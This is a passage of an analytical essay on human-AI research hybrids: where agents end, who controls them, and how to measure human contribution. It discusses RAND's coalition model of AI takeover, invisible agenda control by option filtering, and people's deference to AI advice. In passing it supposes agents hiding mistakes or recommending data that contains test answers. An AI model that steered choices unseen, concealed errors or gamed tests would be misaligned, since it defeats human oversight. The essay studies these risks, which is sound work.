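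The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who might count the stick as part of herself or part of her surroundings depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, the agent in a learning program could be the whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include. Every system, even a rock, behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if adapting means changing its output when the input changes, but not if it means changing the rule that produces the output.

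Where we draw the boundary around an agent can change which policy is best, even when the people and machines stay the same. Suppose AI agents propose data mixtures for training a laboratory's next model, and the researchers reliably catch the bad ones. If we draw the boundary around the AI agents, proposing risky mixtures is a good policy, because a bad one does little harm and a good one may be excellent. If we draw it around the whole laboratory, the agent's action is to train the next model on a particular mixture, and a risky choice is much less attractive.

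Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that most systems allow several frames. Some frames may still be much more useful than others, as Dennett thought. Facts can also depend on a frame without being matters of opinion. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, yet everybody agrees on when she reaches the dining car. Likewise, two observers who frame the laboratory differently can agree on what would happen if all the researchers went on holiday for a month.

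If the argument is right, a hybrid has no single true boundary, but some boundaries suit a given question better than others. We can treat the laboratory as one agent when asking whether it will beat its competitors, but we have to separate the people from the machines even to ask whether progress would continue without people.

### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope that mathematics can find the boundary without anyone having to choose it. Their usual tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) gives a formal definition. If μ stands for what happens inside, η for what happens outside and b for what happens at the boundary, then b is a Markov blanket when:

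P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) × P(μ | b)

Once we know everything about the boundary, learning more about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. In the free energy principle, a theory of how living things keep themselves going, the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses these boundaries, called Markov blankets, to mark where an organism stops. A cell's membrane is a natural example. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) treats the boundary as something that can move and be inferred from data, an approach that would suit a laboratory that starts and stops agents every hour.

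When a researcher gives an agent instructions in the evening and gets its report in the morning, those two documents contain every message between them but may not form a complete Markov blanket. Both may have read the same papers, so the agent's conclusions can match the researcher's opinions in ways that the messages don't explain. The blanket would have to include everything the agent reads. Even a perfect blanket around this agent would not rule out other blankets around its team, the laboratory or the company.

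Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish two things that are both called Markov blankets. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are part of a scientist's model and show which variables a calculation can ignore. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be physical boundaries between agents and their environments. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the success of the mathematics cannot justify treating a Pearl blanket as a Friston blanket, which requires extra philosophical premises. Similarly, a weather model may forecast well by dividing the Atlantic into squares, but its accuracy is not evidence that the ocean itself is divided that way.

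*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same construct, applied to unchanging systems in one case and changing systems in the other, and that the free energy principle can be used as a modelling tool without taking its boundaries literally. That may be enough to defend the principle, but it means the principle can't show where a hybrid really ends. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, describe an intermediate position, in which a blanket is a useful approximation of a real boundary. Even then, something with a boundary need not be an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency that itself uses Markov blankets, explicitly denies that having one makes a system alive or an agent.

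### The whole hybrid as an agent

People already treat some large groups as agents. We say that a company wants to enter a market or that a court has changed its mind. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such statements can be literally true.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. An organised group can meet all three conditions. List argues that calling such a group an agent is more than a figure of speech, because we cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents, and if an explanation needs a property, we have provisional grounds for believing that the property is real. Economists explain firms this way, and List remarks that a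 profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

Many groups are not agents. Pedestrians on a street don't form an agent, and List holds that workers on strike don't either, even though they act together, because the individual workers' aims explain what happens. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree.

A group can even reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose the laboratory leaves decisions about training data to a panel of one researcher and two AI reviewers, who agree to adopt a new mixture only if it is both effective and safe. The researcher thinks it is effective but unsafe, the first reviewer thinks it is safe but ineffective, and the second thinks it is both effective and safe. If the panel votes on effectiveness and safety separately, each passes two to one and the panel adopts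 the mixture, although the researcher and the first reviewer oppose adopting it. List and Pettit argue from such cases that a group's attitudes are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes.

The laboratory plausibly meets the three conditions. Its shared record of results serves as its beliefs, its research plan contains its goals, and it acts by training and releasing models. A researcher with one assistant that drafts her emails probably doesn't form a group agent, since her own goals explain nearly everything the pair does. However, whether we need the group's goals to explain its behaviour may depend on how much we know about its members. This weakens the argument, because group agency would then depend on the observer again.

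On this account, the laboratory was a non-human agent before it had any computers, and List suggests that group agency is a kind of artificial intelligence. A group agent can also survive a complete change of staff. If the company replaced its researchers with AI agents one at a time and kept the same plans, records and procedures, an observer who looked only at the group might see the same agent pursuing the same goals somewhat faster. Studying only the hybrid as a whole is therefore a poor way to find out whether people still have a part in it.

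### What counts as "the AI"

After separating the people from the machines, we still have to decide what is on the machine side. Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of an agent, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) points out. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion (a system that works on its own, responds to its surroundings, takes initiative and deals with other agents) from a stronger one that adds beliefs, intentions and obligations. In the laboratory, at least four things could count as an agent.

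| Candidate | How many in the laboratory | Does it adapt if its actions start to have different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that training produced | One set, shared by all the agents | No, unless the company trains it again |
| One running instance of the model | Several thousand | Yes, within its session, if it learns of the change |
| The model with its tools and memory | One for each continuing job | Yes, and it can keep a note for later sessions |
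| A team of agents | One for each research question | Yes, and it can also redistribute the work |

Kenton and colleagues would usually call the training process an agent, but not the trained policy, because the policy no longer changes. Language models complicate this because they adjust to what is in the conversation even though their weights stay fixed, as Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. For example, an instance that reads in a log that a command now deletes files will stop using the command.

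Miehling and colleagues use "agent" in the engineers' sense, for a language model with tools. They reserve "agentic system" for a collection of agents that works with people, who set the task, answer questions and approve certain actions. They argue that such a system can have abilities its members lack, so testing a model on its own underestimates both what it can do and how dangerous it may be. Their concept of agency covers choosing the means to a given goal and doesn't require the system to choose its goals.

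The best way to count the AI agents in a laboratory depends on the question. Instances that share weights probably share most of their tendencies, so if one is inclined to hide its mistakes, the others are likely to be as well. For questions about motives, then, the laboratory may contain only one AI. But each instance has read different files, and two of them may recommend opposite things on the same morning, so it makes more sense to count thousands of separate agents when asking who knew what.

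### Maps of hybrids

Several authors have tried to sort hybrids into kinds instead of counting the agents in them. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places hybrids on a map with three dimensions: how complex the AI is, how much control people have through feedback, and how rich and lasting the exchange between person and AI is. It describes three regions. In instrumental hybrids, a person directs a simple machine and exchanges little with it, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. In co-operative hybrids, both sides are complex but the exchange is limited, and they must keep working to make their goals compatible. In integrated hybrids, the AI is complex and the exchange is so close that perception and decisions are spread across the person and the AI.

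In an integrated hybrid, the close connection between the person and the AI helps to catch errors quickly, as long as the person can still monitor and correct the AI. When she can't, perhaps because she is lonely and has become attached to a chatbot that always agrees with her, the same connection amplifies errors and delusions. Solé and colleagues call this second case the "humanbot".

On this map, most of the laboratory is a co-operative hybrid because its agents work for hours between messages, though a researcher who has shared her notes with one assistant for years may be part of an integrated hybrid. The map is less helpful about how much control people have, which matters most for takeoff. Its description of co-operative hybrids could cover both a laboratory whose researchers check every result and one whose researchers check only a few. The drawing of the map also replaces human control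 with "human cognitive complexity". The two are different, since by Solé and colleagues' own account even highly intelligent people can end up in a humanbot.

A finer classification looks at each part of an activity separately. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, ask whether the human, the AI or both together form the intention, carry it out, adapt it and set its limits. In their study, 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion chatbot, at first without knowing its conversational goals, and the researchers found that control shifted from turn to turn. The study concerns how agency felt to people in casual conversation, so it is weak evidence about research work. The classification is still useful there, because a single label for a whole project would lose most of the detail about who does what. In the laboratory, the researchers choose the questions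 and set the limits, while the agents form most of the hypotheses and do nearly all of the carrying out and adapting.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) sorts AI agents by whether they have a mandate, which is a person's revocable authorisation to act on their behalf. An agent with a mandate is "delegated", or "symbiotic" if the mandate is standing and the agent stays closely attuned to the person's situation. An agent without a mandate is "autonomous", even if its goals originally came from people and its owner can still shut it down. By this standard the laboratory's agents are delegated, although they think of most of the hypotheses themselves. They would become autonomous if they no longer had a mandate, even if they kept doing the same work.

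## Control: who decides what the hybrid does

A mandate means little if the person who gave it would never notice a reason to withdraw it. The control criterion looks at who decides what a hybrid does and who could change it. By that criterion, the laboratory looked like a human enterprise, because its researchers can reject any result and stop any project. But people also call other powers control, and different parties can hold different powers.

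### Five powers

Control of a hybrid includes the powers to set the goal, come up with options and choose among them, and sometimes to veto the choice or stop the whole process. Engelbart's architect has all five powers. In the laboratory, the researchers set the goal, such as a model that is better at long tasks, and can veto the choice. The agents come up with the options, which are mixtures of training data, and do most of the choosing because they recommend only one mixture.

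A veto gives only partial control. A researcher who can only reject proposals can keep a bad mixture out of the next model, but she cannot get the mixture she would have liked best if nobody proposes it. The power to stop everything is broader, but a company may never use it if a week's pause would lose the company its lead over a competitor.

A person and an AI can also split these powers in an ordinary chat. In the companion chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, participants had the final say over when a conversation began and ended, but the chatbot's persistent questions sometimes made them feel "pushed". When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over.

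Which power matters most depends on the question. The power to set goals matters most for predicting what the laboratory will work on next year. The veto and the power to stop matter most for judging whether people could prevent a disaster, but only if someone would see it coming.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but they had no detailed account of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. The paper adapted these from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons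 and is the person's own. The paper treats the machine as part of that mechanism.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. A system can get good results and still fail this condition, because the condition also covers what the system would do if things were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It made no mistakes, but it was detecting only snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

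An agent in the laboratory could fail in the same way. Suppose it recommends whichever data mixture gives the highest score on a test, while the researchers want a model that is better at long tasks. As long as models that score higher are also better at long tasks, the researchers get what they want. But if one mixture happened to contain the test answers, the agent would recommend it regardless of how the model did on long tasks. The agent is therefore not following the researchers' reasons, even when its recommendations are good.

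Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. She doesn't have to be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that such a weapon may be outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

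The two conditions do not specify which human is in control. The relevant reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the user's, so an agent that refuses a researcher's request because of company policy may still be under human control, though not the researcher's. The conditions also do not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both.

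### Two managers with the same record

Suppose the laboratory's agents need a manager's approval for every recommendation, and she signs them all unread. Formally, nothing happens without her, but her approval is nominal, meaning that she would have given it whatever the recommendation was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being "in the loop" in this way amounts to control, and mention an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reports that researchers warn of people turning into "thoughtless 'approvers'", presumably meaning people like this manager.

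Somebody may still control the laboratory. The agents may track the company's reasons well, and an engineer may understand the agents and accept responsibility for what they do. Both conditions for control would then be met, but the manager's signature would play no part in meeting them.

Suppose another manager reads the reports, knows where the agents tend to go wrong and has made sure that they stop when she tells them to. In a year she has never needed to overrule them. She plausibly meets the tracing condition, and if the agents also respond to her reasons, the laboratory is under her control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control doesn't require a person to act close to the event in time or space, but they do expect people to check their systems beforehand. A pilot, for example, should find out before a flight whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an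 emergency.

After a year, both managers have approved every recommendation, so their records look identical, but they would have responded differently to a bad one. The company could test for this by including a deliberately flawed recommendation among the real ones. It would have to repeat the test from time to time, because someone who never intervenes may slowly lose the ability to do so.

### Counting coalitions

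Groups make many important decisions, and it is harder to say who controls a group. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. The model centres on decisive coalitions. In the usual sense of the term, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human.

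If a committee of three researchers and two AI systems decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a decision. Of the ten possible minimal coalitions of this kind, one consists of the three researchers, six contain two researchers and one AI, and three contain one researcher and both AIs. The researchers can therefore decide on their own, while the AIs need at least one researcher.

If the company replaces one researcher with a third AI, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each. Three contain both researchers and one AI, six contain one researcher and two AIs, and one consists entirely of AIs. The researchers can no longer decide on their own, but the AIs now can.

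| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal winning coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 2 AIs | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI erodes human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. Replacing a researcher with an AI does both at once, but the table also shows each separately. When two AIs join three researchers, the share of coalitions that are all human falls from three out of three to one out of ten. When one of the researchers then leaves, no all-human coalition remains, though the AIs cannot yet decide alone. The third route, AI agenda control, does not require an AI to have a vote.

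The count treats every member as deciding independently, which may be wrong for AIs that run on the same weights. Suppose the two AIs on the five-member committee always vote alike, and each researcher independently is equally likely to vote either way. The AIs lose only when all three researchers vote against them, so they win seven times out of eight. Each researcher is on the winning side only five times out of eight. The count doesn't reflect this difference, because the list of coalitions is the same whether or not the AIs vote independently.

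The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would fit this description too, so one must also look at who is in the coalition to tell whether humans have lost control to AI. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) describes an end state with the AIs in charge and argues that it would be hard to reverse, because the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

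Economic theory gives some support to the worry about skills. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model in which AI agents give people less reason to learn things for themselves. Because individual learning also maintains a society's shared knowledge, that knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and there can be a tipping point. If the model is right, people could lose the ability to take over from AI because it is very accurate, even if it never misbehaves.

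### When AI chooses the options

Suppose the committee of three researchers and two AIs could consider twenty data mixtures, but another AI system, which has no vote, picks the three that the committee sees. The ten minimal coalitions are unchanged, but seventeen mixtures can no longer win. If all three researchers would have preferred one of those seventeen, they can win every vote by voting together and still not get it. Boudreaux told RAND that this kind of control would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out.

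One could correct the count by treating the filter as a member whose consent every option needs. Each of the ten coalitions would then include the filter, so none would be all human. But whoever counts has to know that the filter exists and does more than tidy up the options.

An AI can steer a vote without leaving anything out. Suppose that three researchers disagree about mixtures A, B and C:

- One prefers A to B and B to C.
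- One prefers B to C and C to A.
- One prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three researchers prefer mixture A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on two mixtures and then between the winner and the third, choosing the one they prefer each time, the third always wins. For example, B beats C in the first vote and then loses to A. An AI that sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome, even though only humans vote.

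The laboratory has to filter, because 100 people cannot read everything that several thousand agents think of. Filtering is often harmless, as when a spam filter removes messages that the recipient would have deleted anyway. The tracking condition helps to identify harmless filters. A filter leaves the researchers in control if it keeps what they would want to see, and would keep other things if their reasons changed. The laboratory could check this by showing researchers a random sample of discarded mixtures and recording how often they would have preferred one. Without such a check, a researcher who receives a single recommendation knows very little about the choice she is approving.

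### How often people overrule AI advice

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured overriding directly in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants attempted puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

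Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that 359 participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

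People rejected a chatbot's wrong advice more often when they had incentives and feedback, but they still accepted more than half of it. In an experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether their answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent.

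A supervisor also needs to notice when she doesn't know enough to approve something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Those without AI advice declined 17 to 44 per cent of the questions, depending on the experiment and whether money was at stake, while those with it declined 1 to 8 per cent. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically.

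When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 per cent. The advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves. In the one experiment that measured confidence, confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with AI got more answers right, and they asked for advice less often when they had the choice. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

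Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants' deference to the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But the participants had little way of knowing that, and many had probably used AI that answered other questions well. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people defer readily than that they are foolish to do so.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the laboratory. A researcher who approves an expensive training run knows the field and has much more to lose than ten cents. But the participants who rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice had immediate feedback on their answers, while the researcher may not find out for months that a mixture was bad. The experiments make it risky to assume that a person with a veto will use it when she should, but they don't show how often an expert would fail to.

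A low override rate does not by itself show that people have lost control. Suppose two supervisors each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. One approves everything. The other rejects 18 of the bad ones and none of the good ones, which is excellent supervision. Their override rates are 0 and 1.8 per cent, which would be hard to tell apart in a smaller sample. The useful figure is the share of bad recommendations that people reject, which can be measured only if someone knows which ones were bad. The same caution applies to figures on how often staff at OpenAI and other AI companies intervene while agents work.

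### Delegating as a way of controlling

One might object that people keep control in all these cases because they chose to delegate. The researcher decided to use the agents, and the manager decided not to read what she signed. On this view, both are still in charge, as is a business owner who hires a good accountant and stops checking the books.

Delegation can give people more control over what they achieve. Boudreaux reports using AI to build apps and simulations that once seemed out of reach, but also writes down ideas before asking a model anything, for fear of simply accepting whatever it offers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine. They point out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result.

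The coin also shows that someone can be responsible for an outcome without controlling it. The person who tossed it is responsible for the result but did not decide how it would land, and it would have landed the same way whatever her reasons were. Similarly, the manager who signs without reading may deserve all the blame for a disaster despite having had no influence on what the agents did. For predicting a takeoff, knowing who could change what happens next matters more than knowing whom to blame afterwards.

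The objection also depends on the person having decided to delegate. Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over a limited task, as when she uses a calculator. She has decided what the machine should do and what she will do with the answer. But someone who drifts into accepting an assistant's opinions may never have decided to stop forming her own.

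Even a person who delegates a task deliberately keeps control of it only if they can take it back. Whether the laboratory could do so depends on whether its researchers can still do the work, whether the agents would comply, and how much it would lose by interrupting the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they can restore human decision-making. They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military operations. Such a minimum would achieve little if the people included approved everything without reading it.

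Finally, many reasonable delegations can add up to an arrangement that nobody chose. If each of the 100 researchers sensibly lets agents sort through her options, no human sees the discarded ideas, even though none of the researchers decided that this should happen. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people can lose agency even to AI systems that do what people intend. A researcher might get exactly the help she asks for every day and find after some years that she can no longer judge the work she approves, so that she doesn't know when to stop the agents even though she still can.

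## Causal contribution: how much of a result is due to the human

One person can control a result while another, with no control over it, does most of the work. The contribution criterion is based only on which part causes most of the result. "Most of the result" can be defined precisely in several ways, which can give different answers about the same piece of work.

Suppose a mathematician wonders whether a certain equation has infinitely many solutions, and spends an hour working out how to state the question. An AI system that would never have come up with the question then spends 99 hours proving that there are infinitely many, using an argument she would never have found.

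If we go by working time, her share of the proof is 1 per cent. But if a newer model had found the same argument in 9 hours, her share would have been 10 per cent, although she would have done the same work. Working time also treats an hour of her thinking as equal to an hour of the AI's computing, and there is no obvious reason to equate them.

### Would it have happened anyway?

An idea that goes back to the philosopher David Hume is that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. To write it as a formula, let v(S) be 1 if the people and machines in group S would produce a proof by themselves, and 0 if they would not. Then for any contributor i:

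dependence on i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Without either the mathematician or the AI, there would be no proof, so its dependence on each is 1 − 0 = 1. The two figures add up to 2, so they can't be shares of one proof.

Now suppose that either of them could have managed alone. The AI thinks of the question itself, the mathematician finds an argument herself, and they finish on the same afternoon. If we remove either one, there is still a proof, so the dependence on each is 1 − 1 = 0. By this measure neither of them caused the proof, which can't be right.

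Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round this by letting other things change first. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a factor decisive, its degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

A factor that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any of the six supporters could have changed the outcome alone. No other vote has to change first, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one more vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

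When the proof needs both the question and the argument, each is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. When either contributor alone is enough, each becomes decisive only if the other is removed, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. This is better than saying that nobody caused the proof, but the figures aren't shares, since they add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

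Degrees of responsibility can also depend on how much detail we include in the causal model. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If we record only who threw, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If we also record whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. But to get 1 for Suzy, we have to imagine a case where she doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses anyway. If we rule that case out as unreasonable, her responsibility goes back to 1/2.

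If AI agents find an improvement a week before their human colleagues would have, they are in Suzy's position. People can disagree about whether the agents' responsibility is 1 or 1/2 and still agree that the improvement came a week sooner because of them.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. Someone's degree of blame is the responsibility she should have expected to have, given what she knew beforehand. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a laboratory assigns ten agents one approach each and knows only that exactly one approach will work, each agent has an expected responsibility of 1/10 at the start. Afterwards, the agent whose approach worked has a responsibility of 1 and the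 others have 0, although it may have worked no harder or better than they did.

### Splitting the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce shares. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with whatever the result gains when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that gain over all possible orders. With n contributors, the formula is:

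φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of contributors in S, and the factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly those contributors joined before i.

Two contributors can join in only two orders. If the proof needs both of them, whoever joins second completes it and gets the credit, so each gets 1/2 on average. If either is enough alone, whoever joins first gets the credit, and each again gets 1/2. The split is the same because Shapley values always add up to the whole result and are equal for contributors whose roles are interchangeable. We therefore can't tell from the mathematician's 50 per cent share whether there would have been a proof without her.

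The Shapley value is more informative when the roles differ. Suppose a journal prints a flawed proof unless its editor and at least one of two referees object, and nobody objects. Each of the three could have stopped the proof with one other person, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. But the editor's Shapley value is 2/3 and each referee's is 1/6, because the editor belongs to both pairs that could have stopped the proof and each referee belongs to only one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses an example with this structure to argue for a measure based on the Shapley value.

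### What the machine leaves open

All these measures start from a description of who could have done what. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from statistics over many cases. They ask how uncertain the outcome still is once we know what the machine has done. If Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's output, the human share is:

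Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome Z before we know the machine's output Y, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty left once we know Y. A share of 0 means the machine's output determines the outcome, and a share of 1 means the output gives no information about the outcome.

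Suppose an AI recommends "yes" half the time, and a manager overrules it one time in ten, whether it recommends "yes" or "no". The outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty before the recommendation and 0.47 bits after it, so her share of the result is 47 per cent. If she overrules it one time in a hundred, her share is 8 per cent. Two managers who approved everything for a year, one without reading and one after reading carefully, would both have a share of 0, because the measure covers only the cases that came up.

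Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, where an operator with some information of her own always makes the final decision. When the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent, and when the machine is more than three times as good, her share is close to 0. This assumes that she is rational, knows how good the machine is and weighs mistakes the way its designers do. If she weighs them very differently, she relies on the machine less and her share goes up, even if it is far more accurate than she is. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person kept "in the loop" can have a duty to decide but hardly any influence on the result.

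But the measure counts any variation that the machine doesn't explain as the human's contribution, whether or not it comes from good judgement. A manager who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. The weapon example excludes this case only by assuming that the operator is rational.

The formula divides up uncertainty about the outcome, and a single finished proof leaves none, so we have to apply it to the mathematician over many cases. Suppose she has a good question half the time, the AI is able to find the argument half the time, and the two are independent. A proof needs both, so it appears in a quarter of cases, and the uncertainty about whether it appears, H(Z), is 0.81 bits. If we know that the AI can't find the argument, there will certainly be no proof, and no uncertainty remains. If we know that it can, a proof is as likely as not, which leaves 1 bit.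 The average is 0.5 bits, so the mathematician's share is 0.5 / 0.81, or 62 per cent. The same calculation for the AI also gives 62 per cent.

A contributor that never fails gets a share of 0, even if the result requires it. For example, if the AI could always find the argument, the result would depend only on whether she asked, so her share would be 100 per cent and the AI's would be 0.

The mathematician's share also depends on what Y stands for. In this calculation Y is the AI's ability to find an argument, which doesn't depend on her. If Y is instead the text that the AI returns, a finished proof fully determines the result, and her share drops from 62 per cent to 0. The formula suits people who act after the AI, such as a manager who approves its recommendations, but it misses people who act before the AI, because their influence passes through its output.

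| Measure | Proof needs both | Either is enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | 1 each | 0 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Remaining uncertainty (each succeeds half the time) | 62% each | 62% each |
| Working time | 1% human, 99% AI | Depends on the hours each spent |

### Why there is no single right share

Douer and Meyer reject the degree of responsibility for their purposes partly because most people and machines are neither full substitutes nor full complements. Suppose a laboratory's researchers would produce 10 useful results a year alone, its AI agents would produce 30 alone, and together they produce 100. How much of the 100 is due to the researchers?

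If we count what the researchers could do alone, their share is 10 per cent. If we count what the laboratory would lose without them, it is 70 per cent. The Shapley value is the average of these two figures, 40 per cent. Dividing the 100 results in proportion to what each side produces alone gives the researchers 25 per cent. The arithmetic is right in every case, but each method divides differently the 60 results that exist only because the two sides work together. No further fact about the laboratory would show which division is correct. The mathematician's whole proof is like those 60 results, since neither side produces anything alone.

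A contributor's share also depends on how many others could have done the same job. Suppose nine mathematicians could have asked the question, but only one AI could have found the argument. If the Shapley calculation includes all nine, the AI gets the credit whenever at least one of them joins before it, which happens in 90 per cent of orderings. Its share is therefore 90 per cent, and each mathematician's is about 1 per cent. If only one mathematician could have asked the question but nine AI models could have answered it, she gets 90 per cent, even though the question, the proof and the hours worked might be the same.

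If we want to describe what happened, we can reasonably leave out the other eight, since they did nothing, and we are back to half each. But someone who wants to know whether progress depends on this mathematician has to consider the people who could replace her. For that purpose, it may be more useful to measure how much sooner the proof arrived because of her than to assign her a share. If a colleague would have asked the same question in March, she brought the proof forward by two months by asking it in January. If nobody else would have thought of it for twenty years, she brought the proof forward by twenty years, even if thinking of it took her only an hour.

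### Patents: who had the idea

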